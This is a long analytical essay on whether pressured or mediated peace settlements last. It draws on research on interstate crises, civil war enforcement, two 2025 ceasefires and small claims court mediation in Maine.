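Among pairs still at peace in the eighth year, the risk of renewed violence is about a third higher for mediated pairs than for unmediated ones. A larger share of mediated pairs is nevertheless still at peace, because their risk was lower in the early years and the higher risk since then has not yet offset the difference.

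The share still at peace depends on all the risk accumulated since the crisis. The two shares are therefore equal at the time $T$ when the accumulated hazards match:

$$h_0\,e^{\beta_1}\,\frac{T^{1+\beta_2}}{1+\beta_2}=h_0\,T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=t^*(1+\beta_2)^{1/\beta_2}.$$

With $\beta_2$ at 0.5, the mediated group keeps its lead for about ten years, 2.25 times as long as the hazards take to cross. The formula assumes a steady hazard for the unmediated pairs. In practice the risk of a new crisis probably falls over time, which delays the point where the shares meet, because the years in which mediation is harmful then carry less risk. If the unmediated hazard fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the shares would not meet until about year 18.

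On these numbers, the finding that mediation raises the risk of a new crisis after four and a half years means that the mediated pairs' advantage stops growing at that point, not that they are worse off from then on. Over the first decade, mediated pairs average 7.0 years of peace and unmediated pairs 6.3.

Those eight extra months don't show whether the mediation was worthwhile. A survival curve counts every new crisis alike, so it can't show whether renewed conflict is more violent, as Beardsley warns it may be. Breaking an agreement may also make later ones harder to reach. Beardsley and colleagues' 2024 paper cites research showing that a reputation for reneging can block a settlement even when its terms would benefit both sides.

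### The dispute over manipulative mediation

In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) statistically re-examined Beardsley's evidence on manipulative mediation and reached a different conclusion. Adversaries were substantially more stable after manipulative mediation than after crises with no mediator, but this advantage weakened and became statistically insignificant after several years. Non-manipulative mediation appeared uncorrelated with stability after the crisis.

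They also argue that existing theories either do not imply long-term instability or explain it only with unrealistic assumptions. In the earlier example, A and B sign because of a mediator's aid and would rather fight when it stops. Fading incentives alone might not explain long-term instability, because the war A and B face when the aid ends is the same one they would have fought without a mediator. The agreement delays that war, which leaves nobody worse off. For the long run to be worse, something else has to happen, such as one side using the peace to rearm, or the mediator's deal displacing a better one that the parties were about to reach by themselves.

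Beardsley expects the combatants' demands to change during the peace, and he compares the mediated agreement with one the parties would have reached alone. Whether these assumptions are realistic depends partly on the crisis. If two exhausted governments were a month from a settlement when a great power rushed them into a different one, they lost the agreement they would have reached themselves, but if the crisis was heading for war, mediation did not prevent a better agreement.

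"Statistically insignificant after several years" means only that the data can no longer rule out a difference of zero. If a study had 100 crises with a manipulative mediator and 100 without one, and about 37% of each group were still at peace after ten years, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 13 percentage points either way. A modest lasting benefit or harm would be hard to detect in such a study. Fewer crises can also be observed in the later years. In data that end in 2001, a crisis from 1995 can be followed for at most six years, so any estimate for year ten rests on older crises, most of them from the Cold War or before.

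In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, a short reply to Ruhe and Volg, Beardsley (2021) conceded that survival functions clarify the policy trade-offs in a way that changing hazard rates cannot. He also accepted that lighter, non-manipulative mediation has a less positive effect on the stability of peace than in his original analysis.

He contested the rest. He argued that Ruhe and Volg miss key ways of testing his theory's predictions by ignoring changes in the hazard, and that they misstate some of his theoretical claims. He maintained that almost all of the implications he originally explored remain supported.

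His point about testing is a good one. The theory of fading incentives predicts that the danger rises as the mediator's influence declines, but a survival function shows this poorly because it is cumulative. In the table above, the share of mediated pairs still at peace falls smoothly through year 4.5, with no sign of when their risk overtakes that of the unmediated pairs. That timing would matter to a government deciding whether to renew an aid package in year four, though the survival function is the better guide for deciding whether to mediate at all.

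Both sides agree that manipulative mediation is associated with more peace in the early years and that this advantage shrinks over time. Both now credit light mediation with less lasting peace than Beardsley originally did. They disagree about whether the later rise in risk is evidence that manipulative mediation makes peace more fragile, and about whether the theory gives any reason to expect that.

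Ruhe and Volg may also be answering a different question from Beardsley. They compare manipulative mediation with no mediation, while Beardsley's theory compares agreements reached under pressure with agreements reached more freely. If many crises without a mediator end in no agreement, manipulative mediation could look good by comparison, even if the agreements it produces are less durable than others. The table of 100 crises has this pattern.

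Beardsley has not withdrawn the general claim. In November 2024, his biography in the paper on escalation still described the book as explaining why mediated settlements "tend to be more fragile" in the long run. The biography adds no new evidence, and it concerns mediated settlements in general.

### When the frail agreements survive longer

Even if the hazard of renewed violence does rise late, that would not prove that mediation harmed anyone, because mediation can produce this pattern by prolonging fragile periods of peace.

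Suppose two groups of 1,000 pairs of adversaries start out identical. As in the earlier example, half the pairs in each group are frail, with a yearly risk of 40%, and half are sturdy, with a yearly risk of 5%. In one group, a mediator halves every pair's risk for four years and then leaves. From the fifth year on, each pair's risk is the same as it would have been without her.

| | Unmediated | Mediated |
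|---|---|---|
| Frail pairs still at peace after four years | 65 | 205 |
| Sturdy pairs still at peace after four years | 407 | 452 |
| All pairs still at peace after four years | 472 | 657 |
| New crises in the fifth year | 46 | 105 |
| Hazard in the fifth year | 9.8% | 15.9% |

In the fifth year, the mediated group's hazard is about 1.6 times the other group's, even though the mediator never raised the risk for any pair and the mediated group's share still at peace is always at least as large. Its hazard is higher because it still contains 205 frail pairs, while most of the frail pairs in the other group had their new crisis years earlier.

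A researcher could correct for this if she knew which pairs were frail, and she can measure some of the causes of frailty. Beardsley and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the crisis data includes military spending, alliance ties, the stakes of the crisis, the level of democracy and the durability of the regimes. If frailty also depends on things that no database records, such as a general's private opinion of his neighbour, part of the late rise will remain after every available correction.

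A late rise in the hazard of renewed conflict is therefore weaker evidence for the theory Beardsley wants to test, because fading incentives and surviving frail pairs would both produce it. Even knowing when the mediator cut aid or withdrew guarantees would not fully separate the two explanations, because frail pairs that the mediator's help had kept at peace would also start to fail then.

### What happens to the case for light mediation

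The concession about lighter mediation may matter more for practice than the argument over hazards. Beardsley's 2013 essay offers the rule of thumb that mediators should reserve leverage for cases of mass bloodshed, which assumes that softer agreements are more likely to sustain themselves. If non-manipulative mediation has no relationship to later stability, it may offer little more than no mediation.

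He had partly anticipated this in the same essay, writing that weak mediation carries little risk but may also add little value in a protracted conflict, because the parties already have to be motivated to settle. The 2021 exchange makes that limitation look larger. It also makes it harder to defend a simple choice between fast, brittle agreements and slow, durable ones, at least for crises between states.

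The 2006 finding that facilitation did the most for lasting reductions in tension fits poorly with the later result. Timing does not easily explain the difference, because five years is close to when Beardsley thinks mediation's benefit has run out, and Ruhe and Volg also find an advantage for manipulation in the early years. But the two studies use different measures and models. Beardsley and colleagues compared mediation styles on a yes-or-no outcome, while Ruhe and Volg followed stability over time and used unmediated crises as the baseline. A finding that holds under only one of these choices is a weak basis for telling mediators to avoid pressure.

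Leverage still has drawbacks that durability figures leave out. The mediator usually has to follow through on threats and promises, which is expensive. Beardsley also argues that mediation with leverage makes it harder for a disputant to leave talks that the opponent is using to stall, or that are bound to fail for another reason. A government trapped in such talks may lose ground while its enemy regroups, even if the resulting agreement lasts for years.

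### Which crises get a forceful mediator

Hazard rates and survival curves do not correct for the tendency of forceful mediators to take on harder crises, and the resulting bias can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose that unmediated crises recur at 10% a year, and that forceful mediators take on harder crises that would recur at 15% a year without mediation. Mediation cuts that risk to 5% for four years, after which it returns to 15%.

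| Years since the crisis | Unmediated crises | Mediated crises | The same mediated crises, had there been no mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% at peace | 81% at peace | 52% at peace |
| 8 | 43% at peace | 43% at peace | 27% at peace |
| 10 | 35% at peace | 31% at peace | 20% at peace |

The mediator has improved the odds at every date, but the mediated group has still fallen behind by the tenth year because she was sent to harder cases. A researcher who compares only the first two columns would see the pattern Beardsley's theory predicts, an early gain followed by long-term fragility.

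Selection can also make pressure look more effective than it is. If powerful governments choose crises that would recur at only 6% a year, their agreements will look durable even if their threats and money achieve nothing. After four years, 78% of those adversaries would still be at peace, compared with 66% of the rest. Ruhe and Volg report a similar early advantage and describe it as an association.

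Beardsley's 2010 findings give mixed evidence on which crises get mediators. Mediation is more likely in costlier crises, but also when leaders want cover for concessions, and those leaders have already moved some way towards a settlement. Neither finding shows which of these crises get a manipulative mediator rather than one who only hosts the talks, and the dispute with Ruhe and Volg depends on that distinction.

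A government is also more likely to commit money and troops to a crisis that affects its own interests, and those interests will often keep it involved afterwards. The United States had interests in Egypt and Israel both before and after Carter's mediation. When such a peace lasts, a comparison of mediation styles attributes the effect of decades of attention to the pressure at the signing.

Researchers can narrow these gaps by matching crises, as Pechenkina did for ceasefires, and can report how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn the result. In the example with harder cases, a gap of five percentage points in yearly risk made a helpful mediator appear harmful by the tenth year.

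## Civil war settlements and outside enforcement

The United States pressed Egypt and Israel to sign a treaty in 1979 and kept paying both of them afterward, so we can't learn from their case what happens when outside attention ends. Outside involvement has varied more after civil wars. Foreign governments pushed through some settlements and then lost interest, as in Rwanda, but backed others for years with troops, aid and monitors. If pressured agreements fail mainly because the pressure stops, they should last longer where an outsider stays to enforce them.

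Enforcement matters more after a civil war than after a war between states. When two states make peace, each army usually goes home with its weapons. Rebels often have to give up theirs and live under the government they fought, and whichever side disarms first is vulnerable to attack by the other.

### What aid and troops can each do

Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, uses a simple bargaining model to explain how outsiders can make a settlement hold. Two sides contest a stake worth $R$. Side A thinks it would win a war with probability $p_A$, while B puts A's chance at $p_B$. War would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$, and an outsider pays them $t_A$ and $t_B$ if they keep the peace. Some split of the stake satisfies both sides as long as

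$$p_A-p_B\le\frac{c_A+c_B+t_A+t_B}{R}.$$

In the earlier example, the stake is 100, each side's costs are 10, and the two estimates of A's chances differ by 0.25. The right-hand side is 0.30 while aid worth 10 continues and 0.20 once it stops.

Some kinds of aid can have effects that last after the payments end. Rohner recommends spending on education and productivity, because fighters who could earn good wages give up more by going to war. The prospect of losing those wages could take the place of the aid in the example.

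Troops address a different problem, the advantage of attacking first. Suppose A and B agree about each other's strength, but whichever attacks first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side after costs, and no split of 100 gives both sides 55. Peacekeepers who watch the barracks and the roads might cut the first attacker's chance of winning to 55%. An attack would then be worth only 45, so an even split would hold without any payment. The peacekeepers would have to stay for as long as either side would otherwise gain from a surprise attack. Rohner therefore says that security guarantees must cover the medium and long term, and that outsiders need to plan how to phase them out.

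Outsiders can also make the parties bargain in good faith before they sign a settlement. Danneman studied civil wars that states mediated between 1945 and 1999, and found more rounds of talks and more deals when the mediator was able and willing to hold the parties to genuine bargaining. These outcomes don't show whether the deals lasted.

### Superpowers as mediators

Gurses, Rost and McLeod (2008), in *Mediating Civil War Settlements and the Duration of Peace*, examined how long peace lasted after civil wars from 1945 to 1995. Peace lasted longer after wars in which mediation took place, but mediated agreements and mediation attempts by superpowers shortened it.

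The first two findings are compatible because statistical models of this kind estimate a separate effect for each factor. Suppose, using invented values, that mediation multiplies the yearly risk of renewed war by 0.6, a mediated agreement multiplies it by a further 1.5, and a superpower mediator by a further 1.4. Compared with an unmediated war, the risk would then be 0.6 times as high after mediation without a mediated agreement, 0.9 times as high after a mediated agreement, and 1.26 times as high after an agreement brokered by a superpower. Mediation would reduce the risk overall, even though agreements brokered by superpowers did worse than no mediation.

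This result fits the theory that pressure makes agreements more likely to break down, since a superpower has more leverage than other mediators. But the "superpower" category records only who mediated, so an American envoy who just carried messages counts the same as one who threatened sanctions. For most of those fifty years, the United States and the Soviet Union also armed opposing sides in other countries' civil wars. A superpower mediator might therefore have been one party's sponsor, giving the other party good reason to doubt its promises.

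### Mediators with money and mediators with ties

Reid (2017), in *Finding a Peace that Lasts*, criticizes scholars for equating a mediator's leverage with its material power, and distinguishes two kinds of leverage. Capability leverage comes from economic resources and power, while credibility leverage comes from historical and cultural ties, which give the mediator a better understanding of the conflict. The president of a poor neighbouring country who has known both commanders for twenty years may have a lot of credibility leverage but no money to offer them.

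Reid compared capability and credibility leverage in attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2006. Capability leverage made short-term success more likely, while credibility leverage produced a more durable peace. Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, a summary of the study for practitioners, reports that agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it. According to the summary, Reid reasons that mediators who can't rely on threats and payments have to convince the parties that they are committed to the process, which may take longer. Threats and payments can get the parties to sign without addressing the causes of the war.

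This is the most direct evidence from civil wars that getting a settlement signed and keeping the peace depend on different things, but it concerns mediators' resources and only indirectly their actions. A rich government that only hosts a conference still has capability leverage. The result also does not show that capability leverage shortens peace. Leverage could help get a settlement signed and make no difference afterwards, and a forceful mediator would then obtain extra agreements without making the others less durable.

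The Digest advises mediators always to avoid "mediation with muscle", meaning threats of military action, which goes beyond the study. Its other recommendation, to combine both kinds of leverage in one peace process, follows more naturally from Reid's results.

Credibility leverage may also work through enforcement. A neighbour with historical ties to a country will probably still pay attention to it five years after the signing, because refugees and trade cross the border. If that attention keeps the peace, Reid's finding is stronger evidence for staying involved than for being gentle during negotiations.

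Which disputes mediators take could bias the estimate in either direction. Rohner cites Beardsley's finding that mediators without leverage often take disputes that stronger mediators don't want. If those disputes are harder to settle, weak mediators are better than their results suggest, and Reid's result is more impressive. But a small country may mediate for prestige, as some scholars say of Norway, and prefer conflicts in which it expects to succeed.

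### A null result that rules out very little

Pospieszna and Schneider (2011), in *Power Sharing Provisions and Long-Term Success of Mediation in Internal Conflicts*, tested mediators' behaviour more directly, using 108 mediated agreements, nearly all signed between 1989 and 2004. They counted an agreement as a failure if violence between the same parties restarted within five years, and exactly half failed. Their category of directive strategies, like Bercovitch and Lee's, covers threats and promised support. These strategies had no significant effect on whether the peace lasted, and neither did the type of mediator.

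Power-sharing provisions made agreements less likely to fail. In the main model, an agreement that would otherwise have a 50% chance of failing had only about a 17% chance if it included at least two kinds of power-sharing, such as seats in government and regional autonomy.

They conclude that strategy plays little role in durability, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. In the same model, the estimated effect of a directive strategy is almost exactly zero, with a very wide margin of error. For an agreement that would otherwise have an even chance of failing, the 95% range for the failure rate under directive mediation runs from about 10% to about 90%.

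The models also control for whether a signatory formally withdrew from the agreement. Parties withdrew from 31% of the agreements, and violence resumed after about four in five of those, compared with just over a third of the rest. If parties that sign under pressure tend to withdraw before they resume fighting, controlling for withdrawal removes much of the harm the models are supposed to detect.

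Another difficulty is that the data count preliminary accords as well as final settlements. Six of the failures are Rwandan agreements, from a ceasefire in 1991 to the Arusha Accords in 1993, which all collapsed in a single return to war. Another eight are early steps in the Guatemalan negotiations that ended the war in 1996, so a mediator who divided a hard problem into a series of signed agreements has a worse record than one who waited for a single treaty. Together with Liberia, these countries account for 22 of the roughly 54 failures. Pospieszna and Schneider adjust their margins of error for such clustering by country, but this does not make preliminary accords comparable to final ones. Their appendix also lists the 2005 Aceh agreement as a failure, although their introduction gives it as an example of durable peace.

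The benefit of power-sharing is also uncertain. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) concluded in *The Illusion of “Peace through Power-sharing”* that power-sharing rules do not prevent a return to war, and that how a war ended explains which countries adopt them. Parties that already expect to live together may find it easier to agree on sharing power.

### Peacekeepers and conditional rewards

Pospieszna and Schneider also found no reliable benefit from peacekeeping. In most of their models, agreements that provided for a peacekeeping force failed slightly more often than others, though the difference was not significant. But the variable records only whether the agreement provided for a force, not whether one arrived, so by that measure Arusha had outside enforcement.

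Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, studied peacekeeping operations through a survival analysis of 205 peace episodes since 1990 and six case studies. United Nations peacekeeping in general showed little effect on how long peace lasted, but it did seem to help stabilise the negotiated settlements it supported. Negotiated settlements were also more likely to break down than military victories, so peacekeepers apparently helped most where peace was less likely to last.

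Caplan's comparison with military victories needs some care. As Rohner points out about similar findings, decisive victories may be more common in countries with one dominant ethnic group, and those countries might be easier to keep at peace however their wars ended. Comparisons may also understate the benefit of peacekeepers, since the United Nations may send them to the most dangerous places.

Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, examined missions led by the United Nations between 1989 and 2012 and found that military coercion was neither common nor necessary for peace. Missions often worked instead by making political, economic and legal benefits conditional on compliance. Those that did so saw less renewed conflict, whether or not the Security Council had also authorised them to use force. This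 result held after controlling for observable differences between the conflicts.

The settlement in El Salvador offered the rebels a conditional benefit. The rebel front, the FMLN, most wanted to become a legal political party, but it could do so only by demobilizing, the step that left it most exposed. Matanock and Lichtenheld cite a 1992 State Department document titled "FMLN Legalization – Contingent on Demobilization".

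The effect of outside aid depends on when it is paid. If an outsider gives A aid worth 5 on the day of signing, A can keep the money and still attack, so it again chooses between a settlement worth 52 and a fight worth 55. If the outsider pays in instalments and stops when A breaks the terms, A risks losing most of the aid by attacking. A landlord and tenant can use the same principle by agreeing that the court will drop the case only after the last payment.

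Conditional incentives also put pressure on the parties, who lose benefits if they break the agreement, but the pressure is to carry out the agreement rather than to sign it. A mediator can threaten a government into signing and never contact it again, or make few demands at the signing and then withhold money whenever the parties miss a deadline.

None of these studies directly compares pressured settlements that outsiders enforced with ones they abandoned. Reid describes the mediators, as do Gurses and colleagues. Caplan describes what happened after the signing, as do Matanock and Lichtenheld. Pospieszna and Schneider have information on both the mediators and the aftermath, but their models estimate separate overall effects for directive mediation and peacekeeping.

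The average effect of mediator pressure can hide a large difference between settlements where outside enforcers stay and those where they leave. If pressure raised the failure rate from 30% to 60% when outsiders left, but only from 20% to 25% when they stayed, an average over equal numbers of each would show an increase of about 18 percentage points, which is wrong for both groups. Estimating the two effects separately requires enough agreements with and without pressure in each group, and 108 agreements concentrated in a few countries are too few.

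Such a study would still face a problem that Rohner illustrates with research by Arthur Spirling on treaties between the United States and American Indians. As the Indians lost economic and military strength, the treaties became harsher and fighting declined. The loss of strength explains both changes, so the pattern doesn't show that harsh terms bring peace. Similarly, outsiders who press hard for a settlement and then enforce it are often dealing with a party too weak to resist.

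### Sponsors who hold their ally to a deal, or undo it

Foreign governments don't always enforce agreements neutrally, because many supported one side during the war with troops, weapons, money or sanctuary and still have influence over it afterwards. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, an article on intrastate agreements signed between 1985 and 2004, argues that these sponsors use their influence according to how satisfied they are with the agreement. A satisfied sponsor can make trade and aid depend on its ally's compliance, while a dissatisfied one can make breaking the agreement more attractive by promising weapons for renewed fighting.

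Two-thirds of the countries in the article's data had more than one foreign sponsor during their wars. Agreements lasted longer when the sponsors' economic and political relations with the country improved after the signing. They broke down sooner when the sponsors' relations with the country diverged, for example when one increased its trade while another turned hostile.

The article's main contrast is between Angola and Mozambique. Angola's government had Soviet backing, and the rebel movement UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, had American backing. In 1989 Savimbi linked UNITA's strength in negotiations to American support. UNITA returned to war after losing the 1992 election, which both it and the United States had expected it to win. Peace came only in 2002, with an agreement that the United States supported. In Mozambique, the major and regional powers that had intervened in the war broadly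 backed the 1992 agreement, and the first settlement ended the violence.

The two countries also differed in more than their sponsors' attitudes. Savimbi died in battle in February 2002, weeks before the final Angolan agreement, and his army was close to defeat. The causation behind the statistical finding could also run the other way, with foreign governments trading more with a country because its peace is holding. Trade might fall before fighting resumes only because investors expect the fighting.

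The article's argument implies that some of the most effective pressure a mediator can apply is on governments that take no part in the talks. Threatening a rebel leader achieves little if a neighbouring government replaces whatever he loses. Satisfying that government may be expensive and may require terms that the people of the country at war would not have chosen.

### When the mediating government changes

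A government's promise to enforce an agreement is reliable only if its successors are willing to keep it. In the example of A and B, the aid ended because a new government took office in the mediator's country. Mehrl and Böhmelt (2021), in *How mediator leadership transitions influence mediation effectiveness*, tested a related idea on civil wars between 1946 and 2017. They identified 251 instances of mediation and recorded whether any mediating country changed its leader during the mediation.

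Mediated wars ended at about half the speed once a mediator's leadership had changed. When Mehrl and Böhmelt accounted for mediators not entering wars at random, the wars still ended about 38% more slowly. In their first set of estimates, a mediated war had about a 15% chance of lasting at least 20 years, but about 35% if a mediator's leadership had changed. Mediation efforts were also less likely to produce a partial or full settlement after such a change.

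They attribute this to the loss of trusted information. A mediator spends months learning what each side might accept, and a new leader may bring new envoys or different priorities. Norway's mediation between the government of Sri Lanka and the Tamil Tigers went through two such changes. Kjell Bondevik, who had worked on the conflict since 1990, lost the premiership in March 2000 to Jens Stoltenberg, who had no experience with it. After another change of government in 2001, Norway took months to rebuild its relationship with the Tigers' chief negotiator, although its peace envoy stayed in place.

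Some of the association may arise simply because a long war gives a mediating government more time to lose an election. Mehrl and Böhmelt still found an effect after several checks on timing, though it seemed to weaken over time. The effect was stronger where the mediators were more democratic, as one would expect if new leaders change policy more in democracies.

The study measures how long wars last, so its findings apply to settlements only by analogy. The analogy seems strongest for agreements that rest on an outsider's threats or money. A party that signed to keep an aid package needs to know who will control the budget in three years, and it loses more when the mediator's government falls than parties that chose their own terms. Mehrl and Böhmelt suggest that international organisations may be less exposed to such changes of government than single governments are.

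The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is an example of a change of leader after signing, though the United States was a party to it, not a mediator. The Digest praised American capability leverage for producing the agreement and expressed hope that carrying it out would build credibility. In 2018, a new American president withdrew the United States from the agreement.

### Two agreements of 2025

In 2025 President Trump openly used trade threats and sanctions while brokering several agreements, two of which broke down badly within six months. Such cases can illustrate how a pressured settlement fails, but they can't show whether pressure causes failure, because nobody knows what would have happened without the pressure and failures attract more attention than successes.

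The conflict between Thailand and Cambodia was between states, so it belongs with the crises of the previous section. Fighting over their disputed border broke out on 24 July 2025. Trump told both leaders, whose countries faced threatened American tariffs of 36%, that he would not make trade deals with them while they fought. They agreed to a ceasefire in Malaysia on 28 July, and the United States soon set both tariffs at 19%. On 26 October the two prime ministers signed a fuller declaration in Kuala Lumpur, with Trump present. It provided for removing heavy weapons from the border and for observers from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

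Observers can report violations but can't punish them. Thailand suspended the declaration on 10 November after a landmine injured its soldiers, and heavy fighting resumed on 8 December. The two defence ministers signed another ceasefire on 27 December. Fading incentives could explain the breakdown, since the tariff threat was strongest before the rates were settled. But the border was still in dispute, so unfinished bargaining explains the breakdown about as well.

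The agreement between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo dealt with a war that is partly civil and partly international. The rebel group M23 captured the largest cities in eastern Congo early in 2025. United Nations experts say Rwanda supports the group, which Rwanda denies. The United States imposed sanctions on a Rwandan minister in February and offered the prospect of investment in the region's minerals. On 27 June the two foreign ministers signed an agreement in Washington under which Congo would act against a Rwandan rebel militia on its territory and Rwanda would lift its "defensive measures", in the agreement's wording. A joint committee would oversee compliance, and Trump warned of severe penalties for violations.

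M23 did not sign the Washington agreement and negotiated separately with the Congolese government in Qatar. The agreement therefore depended on Rwanda's influence over an armed group that had made no commitments under it. The Congolese and Rwandan presidents reaffirmed the agreement in Washington on 4 December. Within a week, M23 had entered Uvira, a Congolese city near the border with Burundi. It then announced that it would withdraw at the request of the United States.

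The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025) points out that mediators in such regional wars have to decide what kind of pressure to use and who should apply it. It adds that their strategy will depend on whether they treat the conflict as a civil war with foreign involvement or as a war between states fought inside one country. Washington mostly took the second view and pressed the governments. This gave it some influence over M23 through Rwanda but left the rebels' demands on the Congolese government to the talks in Qatar.

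## Consent and payment in small claims courts

After a civil war, an agreement may need foreign troops or money to last. A settlement in a small claims court usually becomes a court judgment, but courts leave the plaintiff to collect the money. One judge in Portland, Maine, warned litigants that getting the money was "another step entirely", in which the defendant would have to come back and disclose his property. Whether a landlord pays a tenant therefore depends partly on whether he feels he ought to. Small claims courts are a better place than wars to study pressure to enter mediation, because they handle large numbers of similar disputes and some of them send parties to mediation whether or not anybody asked for it.

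### Who paid in Maine

In *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, McEwen and Maiman (1984) studied contested cases in six Maine district courts, where claims could not exceed $800. Academics had begun volunteering there as mediators in 1977, and the state later paid for the service. A typical session lasted twenty to forty minutes, with both parties in the room throughout. If they settled, the mediator wrote out the terms, which the judge nearly always approved. Otherwise they returned to the courtroom for trial, usually the same day.

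The researchers interviewed litigants four to eight weeks after court. If the defendant had not yet paid in full, they followed up by telephone, usually with the plaintiff, six to eighteen months after the case ended. Their compliance analysis covers the 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing something. It relies mainly on plaintiffs' reports, but when both sides gave an account, the accounts matched in 91% of cases.

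| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Settlement negotiated without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Trial after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Trial only | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

The 61% payment rate after failed mediation mostly reflects the type of defendant. Businesses, landlords and public agencies made up 26 of those 36 defendants, and they paid more reliably than individuals whatever the procedure. The main gap remains among individual defendants, of whom 73% paid in full after mediation and 36% after a trial without mediation.

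Some of the gap comes from the terms. Mediated and negotiated settlements included a payment schedule or immediate payment in 58% of cases, compared with 27% of judgments, and nearly everyone who agreed to pay immediately did so. In fourteen cases the plaintiff also took on a duty, such as repairing the faulty swimming pool for which he was seeking payment, and all fourteen defendants paid in full. Mediated settlements were also smaller. McEwen and Maiman report that they averaged 55% of the original claim and judgments 80%, although a breakdown elsewhere in their paper implies a smaller difference.

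McEwen and Maiman then used a logit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to hold the terms and the defendants' characteristics constant. Reaching the outcome by consent still raised the chance that a defendant paid something by about 11 percentage points. Among defendants who paid something, though, consent had no significant effect on whether they paid in full. McEwen and Maiman suspect that some of the motives for making a first payment weaken before the last one is due. The model can't show whether this is right, because some payment schedules were still running at the final interview.

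### Why a grudging promise might still bind

McEwen and Maiman attribute the remaining gap to the difference between agreeing to pay and being ordered to. A defendant who dislikes a judge's order can blame the judge, but one who agrees to pay has made a promise in front of the other party and a mediator. Breaking it would embarrass him and clash with his view of himself as someone who keeps his word. He has often also received something in return, such as a lower amount or more time to pay.

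They accept that this consent can involve pressure. In their account, mediators urge norms of fairness on the parties, some people give in because they can't afford another day in court, and weaker parties sometimes yield to stronger ones. They argue that even a weak party who gives in to an unfair settlement bears some responsibility for it, because she knew she could have refused. They concede that constraints can be so tight that it makes no sense to speak of consent. Their practical test is whether parties actually turn settlements down. In Maine, about 35% of mediations ended without a settlement.

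McEwen and Maiman are more optimistic than Herbert Kelman, whose theory is that people who comply under pressure stop complying once nobody is watching. One defendant in Maine said he had settled because he had a plane to catch and feared the judge would make him pay the whole bill. Kelman's theory implies that he will pay only if someone keeps after him. McEwen and Maiman would expect him to feel obliged to pay anyway because he signed the agreement.

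Their data give some support to the second view. The defendant with the plane to catch was one of several litigants who accepted mediated settlements that they later called unfair. Among defendants who called a mediated or negotiated settlement unfair, 75% paid in full, compared with 83% of those who called it fair. After a trial, the figures were 46% and 63%. So defendants who called their settlement unfair were more likely to pay in full than defendants who thought the judge had treated them fairly.

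Defendants considered only about forty settlements unfair, and perceived unfairness is a poor measure of pressure. A defendant can dislike an amount that nobody pushed him to accept, or be pushed into one he later thinks fair. The researchers did not have the defendant's view in another fifth of the mediated and negotiated cases, and only half of those defendants paid in full. That group may include the most resentful defendants.

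The negotiated settlements fit the consent argument less well. Those defendants had also agreed to pay, but only 48% paid in full, barely more than after a trial. Most of them were individuals, who pay less reliably than businesses, but even among individuals, 40% paid in full after negotiation and 73% after mediation. If a promise alone made people pay, these rates should be closer. The mediator may make a difference by witnessing the promise or by insisting on a payment date. It is hard to tell from 29 cases, and in most of the negotiated settlements the judge had first asked or told the parties to work something out.

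### Chosen and required mediation

Maine's judges described mediation as voluntary, but some made it hard to refuse. Several sent every contested case to a mediator first. A judge in Augusta told one pair of litigants that they could have a judgment that day through mediation or come back more than a month later for a hearing. When one defendant stayed at the bench after the plaintiff agreed to mediate, the judge told him he had nothing to lose.

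McEwen and Maiman asked litigants whether the judge had left the decision to mediate to them or given them little choice. When the parties had chosen mediation, 82.2% of settlements were paid in full, compared with 78.0% when the court had required it. The difference was not statistically significant.

| | Mediation chosen | Mediation required |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to mediation | 94 | 56 |
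| Reached a settlement | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Settlements paid in full | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Settlements with nothing paid | 5.5% | 9.8% |

This is the Maine result that bears most directly on compulsory referral. A court that requires mediation should produce some marginal settlements between parties who would otherwise have gone straight to trial. If those settlements were fragile, the required group would pay less often. It paid in full four percentage points less often, but with 73 settlements in one group and 41 in the other, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with compulsion cutting full payment by as much as 20 points or raising it by about 10.

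Cases in the required group also went to trial slightly more often, at 27% against 22% for the others, so being made to attend evidently did not make these parties feel that they had to sign. This fits the point that the effect of an order to mediate depends on what people expect to happen if they leave, which in Maine was a trial, normally within hours.

Comparing mediated settlements with trials overstates the benefit of mediation, because the parties who settle are probably more cooperative, and no experiment can randomly assign people to reach an agreement. The same figures allow a fairer comparison if everyone sent to a mediator is counted, including those who failed to settle. In the required group, 32 defendants paid in full after settling and another 10 after a trial, which makes 42 of 56, or 75%. Among the 73 cases that could only go to trial, 32 defendants paid in full, or 44%.

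That 31-point gap is too large to be due to chance, and it probably has little to do with the parties' preferences. Many cases went straight to trial only because the mediators were busy or absent that day. Defendants who turned mediation down paid in full about as often (45%) as defendants who never had the option, so refusing it did not predict nonpayment. But the courts did not assign cases at random, and the cases in which mediation was required may have come disproportionately from certain judges. Plaintiffs also obtained some of the gain by accepting less than a judge would have awarded.

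### Defendants who already admitted the debt

Neil Vidmar, a psychologist who studied a small claims court in London, Ontario, thought that defendants' admissions of debt explained much of what McEwen and Maiman credited to consent. In *The Small Claims Court* (1984), he points out that many defendants admit owing at least part of the claim. In his example, a firm sues a customer for $900 for rebuilding a fireplace. The customer admits owing $600, because he bought $200 of the materials himself and kept count of the hours that the workmen sat idle. If the court awards $600, the records show that the firm won two-thirds of its claim, although it won none of the $300 in dispute.

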